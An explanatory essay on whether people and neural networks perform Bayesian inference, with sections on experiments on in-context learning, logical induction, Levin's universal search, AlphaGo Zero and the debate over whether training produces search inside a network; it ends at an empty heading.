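Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun, Hassabis and Chen all agree that no finite system is good at everything computable, and that people can learn a remarkable range of things. Goldfeder and colleagues use "general" to mean good at everything computable, while Hassabis uses it to mean able to learn the kind of range that people can. The "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that Goldfeder and colleagues propose would surpass people at every human task, so most people would call it extremely general. They reply to the objection that this is semantics by saying that a field should describe its goal accurately, because researchers who think humans are general may aim only to copy them. That may be good advice, but it is not a reason to doubt that a mind can be general in the ordinary sense.

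Two disagreements remain after the change of wording. One is whether a given amount of computing and data achieves more in one broad system or in many narrow ones. The answer depends on how much structure real tasks share, and could easily be different for a system covering proteins and laundry than for one covering law and history. The other is how quickly present models learn what is really new to them. LeCun thinks they fail at this, and no theorem about all possible functions can settle whether he is right.

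## Do people and neural networks actually perform Bayesian inference?

People and neural networks come very close to Bayesian inference on some tasks and depart clearly from it on others. They do best on kinds of problems they have met many times before, such as judging size by sight and touch for a person, or continuing a sequence like those in its training data for a network. They do worse when a new problem is stated in words and numbers, unless they work through it step by step. This pattern fits the claim that Bayesian inference is an ideal that systems approach with practice, but gives much less support to the claim that intelligent systems perform Bayesian inference internally.

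### Sight, touch and a medical test

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks carried out one of the best-known tests on people in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002). Their participants judged the height of a raised bar that they could see, feel or both. The apparatus let the researchers blur the picture with noise and make the seen height differ by a few millimetres from the felt height. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, and the observer has no prior preference for any height, the Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the two, with

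weight on sight = σ²(touch) / (σ²(sight) + σ²(touch))

where σ is the typical size of each sense's error. A noisier picture should therefore make people rely more on touch.

Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately before combining them. People could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height by touch alone. By sight alone, they could detect about 4 per cent with a clear picture and 20 per cent with the noisiest one. From these figures, the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest. As the picture got noisier, people's judgements using both senses shifted towards touch roughly as predicted, and their precision also matched the prediction. The researchers had fixed the predictions in advance from the single-sense measurements, so they could not adjust the model to fit the results. But the model's prior is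 flat, so the experiment tests only how people weigh two pieces of evidence.

People are much worse at using priors given to them as numbers. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) told 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people, then asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The most common answer, from 27 of the 60, was 95 per cent. The correct answer is about 2 per cent if the test never misses a case, because among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones test positive along with the one who is ill. Only 11 people gave that answer. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because people ignore how common the disease is.

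The wording accounts for part of the difficulty. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) restated problems like this one as counts of people instead of percentages, the share of Bayesian answers rose from 16 to 46 per cent, though most answers were still wrong.

People follow Bayes' rule more closely when the probabilities are their own. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) revisits experiments by Cao and colleagues (2019), who asked participants for their priors, likelihoods and posteriors in scenarios such as whether a man or a woman was a pilot. Each person's posteriors were close, though not identical, to those that Bayes' rule gives from their other answers. This tests consistency, not accuracy, so a person with a prejudiced prior can pass. Language models also did well, but in one of the studies 99 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, because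 the model had given the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives certainty whatever the prior, which makes it easy to match.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

Almost any judgement is consistent with Bayes' rule under some prior. Suppose the householder with the noise in her roof was still 90 per cent sure that a branch was making it, even after a bang silenced it. She would seem to have ignored the evidence, but a modeller could say that she must have been 96 per cent sure before the bang, and Bayes' rule would then give exactly 90 per cent.

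In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that modellers can choose the priors, the likelihoods and the penalties for errors after seeing the data, and seldom check whether a non-Bayesian model would fit as well. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complain that much Bayesian research, like behaviourism, ignores how the brain represents information and what steps it takes to process it. They think a Bayesian model's psychological content comes mostly from the choice of hypotheses and priors, which researchers rarely test.

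The size-weight illusion shows why the critics worry. When two objects weigh the same, people usually feel that the smaller one is heavier. Larger things tend to weigh more, so a Bayesian who expected this should judge the larger one to be heavier, and some researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) then showed that a Bayesian model can produce the illusion if people infer the relative densities of the two objects under suitable priors. Their explanation may be correct, but the illusion is not evidence that people perform Bayesian inference if the opposite mistake would also have counted as Bayesian.

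Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They describe the Bayesian approach as a framework for building models. Researchers should judge the framework by how productive it is, they argue, while individual models make predictions that can fail. They deny that the approach assumes people are optimal. They say a Bayesian model describes a problem the mind has to solve and the ideal solution, and leaves open how the brain finds an answer. Bowers and Davis answered that many published papers had claimed much more than this.

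The reply is a good defence of a research method, because a prior that a modeller invents for one task can be tested on another. For example, the householder who started out 96 per cent sure it was the branch should be slow to change her mind, whatever she hears next. But Griffiths and colleagues defend Bayesian inference mainly as an ideal, so the claim about mechanism remains unsupported.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) later made the ideal more realistic by asking, in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, how a mind can make the best use of limited time and computing power. One application is anchoring, in which people who estimate a quantity start from some number and don't move far enough away from it. If every adjustment takes time, stopping early can be the best policy. The bias should then grow when time matters more and shrink when mistakes matter more, and Lieder and colleagues found both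 effects in experiments in 2018. Modellers could choose how much weight to give thinking time after seeing the results, so this approach is most convincing when the experimenters themselves vary how much time matters, as they did here.

### Why predicting the next item leads to Bayes' rule

Testing whether a neural network is Bayesian is easier than testing whether a person is, because researchers can choose everything the network experiences. There is also a simple mathematical reason to expect a network to approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose a network learns to predict coin tosses. Half the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time, and the other half 20 per cent. Each training sequence comes from one coin and is not labelled with the coin's type.

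Consider all the training sequences that begin with heads. By Bayes' rule, 80 per cent of them come from coins that favour heads. The next toss is therefore heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of these sequences. A network trained to minimise log loss does best by giving heads a probability of 0.68, because that is how often heads comes next. This is also exactly what a Bayesian would predict after averaging over the two kinds of coin. The same holds for every other opening, and for any mixture of tasks:

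average loss = lowest possible loss + D(Bayesian prediction ‖ network's prediction)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over openings. It is zero only when the two predictions agree, so lowering the loss moves the network towards the Bayesian answer without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Researchers call this amortised inference. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and the network then gives an approximate answer in a single quick step.

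The argument applies to a network that reaches the lowest possible loss, but a real network may be too small to do so or may stop training too soon. The prior is the mix of tasks in the training data, which may not match the mix in the world. An opening that never occurs in training doesn't affect the loss, so we can't infer from the argument how the network will respond to it.

### How close do small networks get?

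Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the gap in bits. They trained transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the Bayesian prediction, and drew new hidden parameters for every sequence so that memorising old parameters would not help. In the hardest version, each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values. The two values changed independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs differed between sequences. A predictor that works out the pairs has to learn only 68 transition probabilities instead of 256.

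After 1,024 symbols, a Bayesian predictor that had information about the pairs but not the code lost 0.038 bits more per prediction than a predictor with complete information. This excess loss was 0.124 bits for a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs, 0.134 and 0.143 bits in two runs of two-layer transformers, and 0.040 bits for eight-layer transformers with more training. The larger networks had learned the hidden structure and were using it almost as well as possible.

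Feder and Urbanke then looked for mistakes that a Bayesian would also make. They trained networks on pairs with a fixed code, then shuffled the symbols without warning. A Bayesian that is certain of the old code gives every other code a probability of zero, so no amount of data can make it recover. In another test, they replaced one or both of the hidden processes in the middle of a sequence. Bayes' rule implies that two replacements should add twice as much prediction loss as one.

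| What the researchers measured, in bits | Bayesian predictor | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving over 256 tosses from training only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per prediction with a hidden code | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Extra loss per prediction after shuffling the symbols | 2.299 | 2.309 |
| Extra loss per prediction after replacing both processes | 0.345 | 0.350 |

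The match in errors is better evidence than the match in successes, because many methods could predict these sequences well but few would fail by the same amount when the rules change. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports similar accuracy on a different family of tasks. For a transformer trained on 12.8 million prompts, the squared difference between its answers and the Bayesian answers was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts.

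These experiments build on two papers from 2021. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues generated artificial documents that each followed one of several hidden "concepts" (*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*). They proved that an ideal predictor of such documents could also infer the concept behind a list of examples in a prompt, even though the list looked unlike any document. The networks they trained were more accurate when given more or longer examples, but could not learn from the examples if all the training documents shared one concept. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues drew whole datasets from a chosen prior and trained transformers to fill in missing values (*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*). The networks almost perfectly imitated a type of Bayesian model with a known exact solution. On harder models, they were more than 200 times as fast as standard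 approximations. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) reports that a descendant of this method is now the most accurate for small tables of real data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues took the idea furthest by training networks on the output of random programs. They wrote the programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. Nobody can calculate the ideal prediction for such data, so they compared the networks with a rough upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, and all the networks did better than that limit. But when the sequences were four times as long as in training, the transformers did badly, often going from best to worst of all the networks tested. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) suggests that the cause was the way they encoded position, since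 they had never seen a position beyond 256. A real Bayesian would not get worse at a task because it had seen more data, so the transformers had learned to give Bayesian answers within the range of their training, but not a procedure that works at any length.

### What prior does a network learn?

Two different posteriors can produce the same forecast, so good predictions do not fully reveal a network's beliefs. Aswadi and colleagues therefore have the network continue a sequence many times. If it learned from coins with all possible biases, the share of heads in each long continuation is a sample from its implicit beliefs about the coin. Continuations that start from nothing reveal its prior, and those that start from 32 tosses, five of them heads, reveal its posterior. Both closely matched the exact Bayesian answers, which is good evidence that the network combines a prior with data as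 Bayes' rule requires.

In these experiments, networks also learned to handle new tasks by departing from the exact Bayesian answer for their training data. If all the training sequences come from just eight tasks, that answer gives every other task zero probability, and networks trained on so few tasks behaved in roughly this way. As the number of tasks grew, the networks began to behave as if any task of the same general kind were possible, although a prior limited to the training tasks would still have given a lower training loss. Longer training could undo this change. With 32 tasks, networks learning linear regression first approached the broader prior and later moved towards the narrower one.

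A network's prior therefore comes partly from the training mix and partly from the network's own inductive bias. On unfamiliar prompts, the regression network that had learned from eight tasks matched neither prior, and Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network or their method of reading its beliefs caused the mismatch. Li and Teng prove a bound on prediction error when tasks are rarer in training than in use. If a predictor's average loss is within η bits of the ideal, and no task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the error is at most on the order of log C + C × η. The bound doesn't cover tasks that were missing from training, because no value of C is then large enough.

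### Language models

Language models learn from text in which nobody has specified the tasks or the prior, so Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested them in several ways in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. One test looks for a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose money. For example, if a model gives the two teams in a final probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 of winning, it should be willing to pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that will return exactly 1. In another test, the models play Twenty Questions about animals. In a third, they identify invented proteins from the results of invented experiments, while a computer calculates the correct posterior.

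The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. When recent models reasoned step by step, they calculated the exact posterior in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also write and run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

This improvement supports the idea that more capable systems get closer to the Bayesian ideal. It is weak evidence about mechanism, because a model that writes out Bayes' rule and calculates the answer is applying a theorem it has learned, just as it could apply the rules of chess. The models' behaviour without deliberate calculation is better evidence about whether inference is their basic mode of operation, and those results are mixed.

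*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at inferring hidden quantities from a series of messages, and some of their updates matched the Bayesian posterior. But they did not reliably use what they had inferred to make better predictions. A system that predicted from a posterior would not have this problem.

The order of evidence also affects the models when it shouldn't. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes simulated trials in which models came fairly close to Bayesian updating by default. But when weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, even when the models were told to update by Bayes' rule. A juror who averages the strength of the evidence will make this mistake, whereas a Bayesian adds the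 evidence up, so a weak clue pointing to guilt can only raise the probability. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that updating is roughly Bayesian but deteriorates over long interactions.

### A property that Bayesian predictions must have

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make the most systematic case against the claim that language models perform Bayesian inference, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts a 70 per cent chance of recovery for the next one. If the order of the patients doesn't matter, its prediction for the hundredth patient must also be 70 per cent, since it has no information that tells them apart. Now let the model invent results for the patients in between, add them to its prompt and predict the hundredth patient. Any one set of invented results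 may change the prediction, but the average prediction over many sets must still be 70 per cent. Otherwise the model has learned something from data it made up. Mathematicians call this requirement the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 simulated coin tosses in the prompt, most models satisfied the property over the next 25 tosses, though GPT-4 often did not. Models violated it more often over the next 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property in the main test. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it on short descriptions of patients' symptoms. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian's would. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

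Small errors can accumulate in such a test. A model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers, which makes the failures they found there more serious.

A defender can also question the assumption that order doesn't matter. In ordinary text, a row of zeros and ones is often a code or a pattern, and a Bayesian who allowed for this could make different predictions for the next digit and the hundredth. This reply may be right, but it saves the hypothesis by changing the prior after seeing the results, which is what Bowers and Davis complained about. It would be more convincing if someone first measured the model's expectations about patterns and then predicted the violations from them.

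Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much worse this makes their predictions. They prove that if a model sees examples in a random order, its average extra loss compared with a Bayesian predictor equals the extra loss of a predictor that averages the model's answers over all orders, plus a penalty for sensitivity to order. Both can be small. With 1 per cent of even odds mixed into their predictions, two versions of the Qwen2.5 model lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits more than the Bayesian predictor when predicting a two-valued symbol after 256 examples.

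After 256 examples, though, almost any sensible method will be close to the Bayesian answer, so the comparison with few examples is more informative. After one example, a method that copies the observed frequencies would give every other symbol zero probability. The models still gave unseen symbols a substantial probability, as Bayesian inference would, and their predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies. Both sides can therefore be right, because the models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but on simple problems their predictions are often nearly as good as if they did.

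### Is deep learning a cheap form of Solomonoff induction?

Everything so far concerns trained networks. A bolder proposal is that training itself approximates Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, the AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq debates his version of this proposal with Kaarel and Dmitry.

Suppose every program exactly 100 bits long is equally probable. If a hypothesis needs only 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs express it. Only 2^70 programs express a hypothesis that needs 30 bits. The simpler hypothesis is therefore 1,024 times as probable, as in Solomonoff induction, even though no rule explicitly favours short programs. Lucius suggests that a network's parameters work similarly. A simple function leaves many parameters free to vary, so far more parameter settings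 produce it than produce a complicated one. Training would then usually find a simple function that fits, because such functions take up most of the parameter space.

Gradient descent, however, moves from its starting point by small steps that each reduce the error, rather than picking at random from all the settings that fit. Kaarel and Dmitry point to the parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a secret subset of the input bits is odd. With 100 input bits, naming the subset takes 100 bits, so a Solomonoff predictor would make at most about 100 mistakes, plus a fixed number for the rest of the program. Ordinary algebra can also usually find the subset from a little over 100 examples. But on random inputs, a rule that leaves out even one bit of the subset is right only half the time, no better than guessing. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no sign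 that it is close, and can fail to find a rule that is simple to state.

Dmitry concludes that what a network learns depends at least as much on which solutions training can find as on which are simplest. Lucius agrees, and calls the original argument a simplified first sketch. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) adds to the doubt. It reports that approximating true Bayesian averaging over a network's parameters gave worse predictions than ordinary training. If ordinary training worked because it approximated that average, a better approximation should have improved predictions.

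Another objection is that a network is a circuit of fixed size that performs the same number of steps on every input, whereas Solomonoff's programs can have any length and run for any time. A few lines of code can find the ten-thousandth prime number by testing one number after another, but a network with 100 layers has to produce its answer in 100 stages. Defenders can limit the comparison to programs of a certain length and running time, as Lucius's counting argument partly does already. But a function with a short, slow program may need an enormous circuit, so what is simple for a program may be very complicated for a network. According to a comment on the debate, it is an open problem to show that a random choice among circuits favours simple functions, as a random choice among programs does.

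The limit on running time is less serious for a language model that reasons in writing, because it can take more steps on a harder problem. Its prompt can also contain instructions that are not in its parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues mention written reasoning as one way around the limits of a network's depth, and note that networks can sometimes find shortcuts that need many fewer layers than the original program has steps. But training still adjusts a fixed number of parameters and does not search through programs of every length.

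Zach Furman's essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) defends a looser connection, the hypothesis that deep learning searches for simple programs that explain the data, though by a method quite unlike Solomonoff's. The clearest evidence is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. It trained on about 30 per cent of the possible sums and soon memorised them, but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers who examined its parameters found that it had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding them as angles. Both the memorised table and the angle method fitted the training data, and the network ended up with the angle method, which is more compact.

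Furman uses "program" to mean any solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. A circuit fits this definition, so the objection about fixed size is much weaker. But the definition weakens the link to Solomonoff induction, whose guarantees depend on including every program, however long it runs. Furman admits that such clean examples are rare and do not show that networks generally prefer simple solutions. He suggests that most networks look messy because researchers lack the right concepts, as neuroscientists would if they studied a games console one transistor at a time. He may be right, but this explanation means that failing to find a program in a network can never count against the hypothesis. A fairer test would be to predict which new tasks a network will learn quickly, and parity shows that the length of the shortest program is not enough to predict this.

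## Does search add anything that inference from experience lacks?

Search adds candidates to consider and a way of dividing limited time among them, which Bayes' rule does not provide. An ideal reasoner would need neither, because it would have every hypothesis from the start and would already know everything that followed from its beliefs. Real reasoners have to work out the consequences of their beliefs, and they can learn a great deal by doing so without observing anything new.

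The rules of chess determine, for every position, whether White, Black or neither player can force a win. There are more than 10^40 positions, and nobody knows the answer for the starting position. A player who thinks for ten minutes may find that a sacrifice wins, although she has received no new information about the position. Mathematicians are in the same situation, since their axioms already determine which theorems follow. If probabilities should change only when evidence arrives, it is hard to see what the player or the mathematician has learned.

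### Why a perfect Bayesian never needs to think

Someone who knows what program a computer is running can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The output may depend on a coin toss she did not see, so she has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which she has not had time to calculate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) calls uncertainty about the coin empirical and uncertainty about the digit logical.

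Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. That statement follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. She must be equally sure of every other mathematical truth, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950.

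The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability rests on the same impossible requirement. The argument is that anyone who breaks these laws can be sold a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also sell a losing bet to anyone who has not. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) credits this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Its remedy is to protect the reasoner only from bookmakers whose computing power is also limited.

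### Betting on theorems

In logical induction, a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. A theorem prover runs in the background and slowly adds to the list of proved sentences. Traders, which are simple programs, buy and sell at each day's prices. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

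Suppose the market prices every sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, and a trader sells one share in each. About a tenth of the digits checked so far are 7s, so the trader would collect 20 cents a share and pay out 10 cents on average. The price has to fall to about 10 cents to stop these profits from growing for ever, which matches the sensible probability of 10% for a digit that nobody has calculated.

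Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion for every such trader at once. Its prices converge, and their limits obey the laws of probability. Even before they converge, the prices often match results the theorem prover has yet to reach. For example, if a program's outputs always fall within a certain range, the prices come to reflect this, often long before anyone could run the program on the inputs in question. The algorithm also gives sensible prices to sentences that nobody can ever prove or disprove. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on a proof would measure provability, not truth. Logical induction instead values each trader's shares in every assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has shown so far, which makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up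 to one in the limit.

This is encouraging for the inference view, because it makes thinking look like learning from experience, with proved theorems as the data. But the algorithm does not change its prices by applying Bayes' rule to each new theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that its way of updating is "not very transparent", that the algorithm wastes computing power, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run.

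A more important limitation here is that logical induction covers what to believe as calculations come in, but its algorithm does not choose which calculations the theorem prover does next. Search is largely a matter of making that choice. A chess player, for example, picks a promising move and looks at the replies, rather than waiting for proofs about her position to arrive in a fixed order.

### Levin's universal search

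In 1973 Levin described a search method that works on any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all possible programs side by side and tests whatever they print. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time, just as it halves a program's weight in Solomonoff induction. A 20-bit program therefore gets about a millionth of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to print a correct answer, the search finds it within about a billion steps.

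Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the general bound, which leaves out some fixed overheads:

time to find the answer ≤ 2^ℓ × T

Here ℓ is the length in bits of a program that solves the problem, and T is its running time. No method designed for one kind of problem can beat universal search by more than a constant factor, however large the problem is. But that constant can be very large, as the figures for a program that runs for 1,000 steps show.

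| Length of the program | Steps to find it | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^33 | 3 million times the age of the universe |

Sixty bits is less than eight typed characters, so universal search is useless for most programs anyone would want. It also learns nothing from the problems it solves, so a second problem of the same kind would take just as long.

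### How learning shortens a search

Solomonoff saw in 1986 that experience could reduce the constant. Achille and Soatto develop his idea with the example of a solver that keeps a list of programs that have worked. If the same piece of code appears in many of them, the solver can give it a short name, and every program that uses it becomes shorter. Mathematicians do the same when they turn a common series of steps into a named theorem. A name that shortened a program from 60 bits to 40 would cut the search in the table from 37,000 years to 13 days.

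Their general result is

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where D is the past data, h is the solution and I(h : D) is the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the description of the solution. Since a length of ℓ bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−ℓ), the same result says that search time is running time divided by the probability that the solver gives to the solution. Learning raises that probability. Search and inference therefore fit together neatly here, with inference supplying the odds and search paying for whatever uncertainty is left.

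Guessing part of a solution does not reduce the search needed on average. A lock with 20 switches has about a million settings. A burglar who guesses ten of the switches has only 1,024 settings left to try, but the guess will be right only once in 1,024 attempts. Dividing the tries by the chance of success still gives about a million. Achille and Soatto conclude that it can be very wasteful for a language model to generate one complete line of reasoning after another until one works, because a few hopeless attempts may run on almost without end. It is better to keep several approaches open and share the time among them, as people do when they leave a stuck proof and come back to it.

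They treat time as the central quantity because, for a problem with checkable answers, accuracy alone is not evidence of learning. Anyone with unlimited time could prove any provable theorem by listing all possible proofs, without having studied mathematics. They call systems that rely on such brute force "savants" and argue that larger models may come to rely on it too, scoring higher with less insight. Soatto's popular article *Intelligence isn't about parameter count. It's about time* lists signs that a system lacks intelligence, such as taking as long over a task the tenth time as the first.

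The argument is right about the limit, but no real system is close to it. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^2954 possible pages of 2,000 characters. No conceivable computer could find even a one-page proof by going through them, so a model that finds long proofs must get nearly all its efficiency from what it has learned. Counting time is still useful because it distinguishes a system that needs an hour from one that needs a year.

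### AlphaGo Zero

In Levin's method, the results of one search don't make the next search easier. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017, used what it found in each search to make later searches easier. It began with the rules and no human games, and learned by playing against itself.

Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. During training, the program then explored 1,600 continuations before each move. At every branch it favoured moves that had led to good positions so far, plus moves that had a high p but few visits. The share of visits that each move received, written π, is usually a better guide than p, because it takes account of what happens next. When the game ended with result z, training adjusted the network to reduce

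(z − v)² − Σ π × ln p

together with a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term is small when the network forecast the result well, and the sum makes p imitate π.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent. Reading ahead shows that the move captures a large group of stones, so the search makes 1,000 of its 1,600 visits to that move. Training then raises the network's probability for the move from 10 per cent towards 62.5 per cent. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts from a better guess and can use its visits to look further ahead.

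*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) compares the finished program with its own network using Elo ratings, in which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
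| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Search was clearly still necessary, even after good training. Yet the network alone, choosing each move without search, was nearly as strong as the version that had beaten the European champion using search. Training had turned a great deal of slow calculation into quick judgement, which is amortised inference in the strict sense.

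The 29 million games used to train that version contained no information that wasn't already in the rules, so a logically omniscient reasoner would have learned nothing from them. One can count the games as experience, since they shaped the program, but the program produced that experience by calculating.

Mathematics has no opponent who improves with the learner, so in 2022 OpenAI replaced self-play with a collection of unproved statements of varying difficulty. A language model suggested steps, and a search assembled them into proofs. The model then trained on the successful proofs to prepare for harder problems. Learning from search in this way still requires a reliable test of success, which both Go and formal proof provide.

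### Would training produce search inside a network?

DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaGo Zero's search by hand. John Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that training could produce something similar inside a network. He defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. This is broader than generating candidates and testing them, which he considers a poor description of how people plan. For example, a shopper with a full diary finds a free hour and then picks a shop near where she will be then, rather than imagining hundreds of complete trips.

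Computer scientists use the term relaxation for ignoring most of a problem's constraints, solving the easier problem that remains and using its solution as a guide. If one ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest route is a straight line to the exit, and its length helps to decide which corridor to try. Since relaxation can produce rules of thumb for very different problems, a general searcher need not know them all in advance. Wentworth adds that such rules usually depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, checking the diary first works for planning a dentist's appointment as well as a shopping trip.

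He expects training to favour general search because one routine that accepts any goal should take fewer parameters than a separate plan for each goal. The routine can also call itself on smaller problems. Someone looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, can use the same method to find a route to Sacramento first.

Ivan Vendrov had argued the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). The shortest program for a task is often a search, but it may be very slow. For example, one of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it until it is in order, and ten items have over three million possible orders. A network has a limited number of steps, so it can't use the ones it spends comparing candidates for better rules of thumb. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce something more like a "diffuse bundle of heuristics", except on tasks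 such as random mazes, which have few regularities to learn. Wentworth's reply moved him substantially towards expecting search, though he still rejected the argument that training favours search because it is compact.

Some of the dispute is about the meaning of "search", because Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates many candidates, and by that standard people do not search much either. His point about limited steps is serious for a single pass through a network, but much less so for a language model that reasons in writing. In Achille and Soatto's example, a model has to find the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. It recalls a theorem that reduces the possible whole-number solutions to 32, tries 1 and −1 without success, and finds that 2 works. It then factorises what is left and gets 5 and −12 directly.

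Learned knowledge cut the candidates from infinitely many to 32, a short search found one solution, and algebra made further search unnecessary. Achille and Soatto warn that written reasoning may not reflect the underlying computation, since models sometimes reach correct answers after writing only dots. But models of this kind can clearly search in writing. Neither Wentworth's argument nor Vendrov's settles whether they also search within a single pass.

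### Where new hypotheses come from

No evidence could lead the householder to suspect the loose cable. But suppose that, after two bangs have each silenced the noise, she asks what else is up there and remembers the cable. She decides that she should have given it a prior of 0.05, and that a bang would stop it rubbing nine times in ten. She scales down her other priors to make room and redoes the calculation. She now gives the cable a probability of 0.18, and the squirrel falls from 0.65 to 0.54.

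Bayes' rule did the scoring, but it did not produce the cable, and no new observation made her revise her beliefs. Philosophers call the difficulty of fitting such cases into Bayesian theory the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. In his best-known example, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy. The calculation gave physicists a strong reason to believe the theory, although the observations were old.

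A defender of the inference view can reply that the idea of the cable was available to the householder all along, because her language could express it, and that an ideal reasoner would have put some weight on everything expressible. Logical induction takes a middle course, since its algorithm adds traders one at a time from an endless list. But working through a fixed list is a very slow way to find ideas, as Levin's search shows. The householder thought of the cable in seconds because she searched among things in roofs that can move.

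### Two AI proofs

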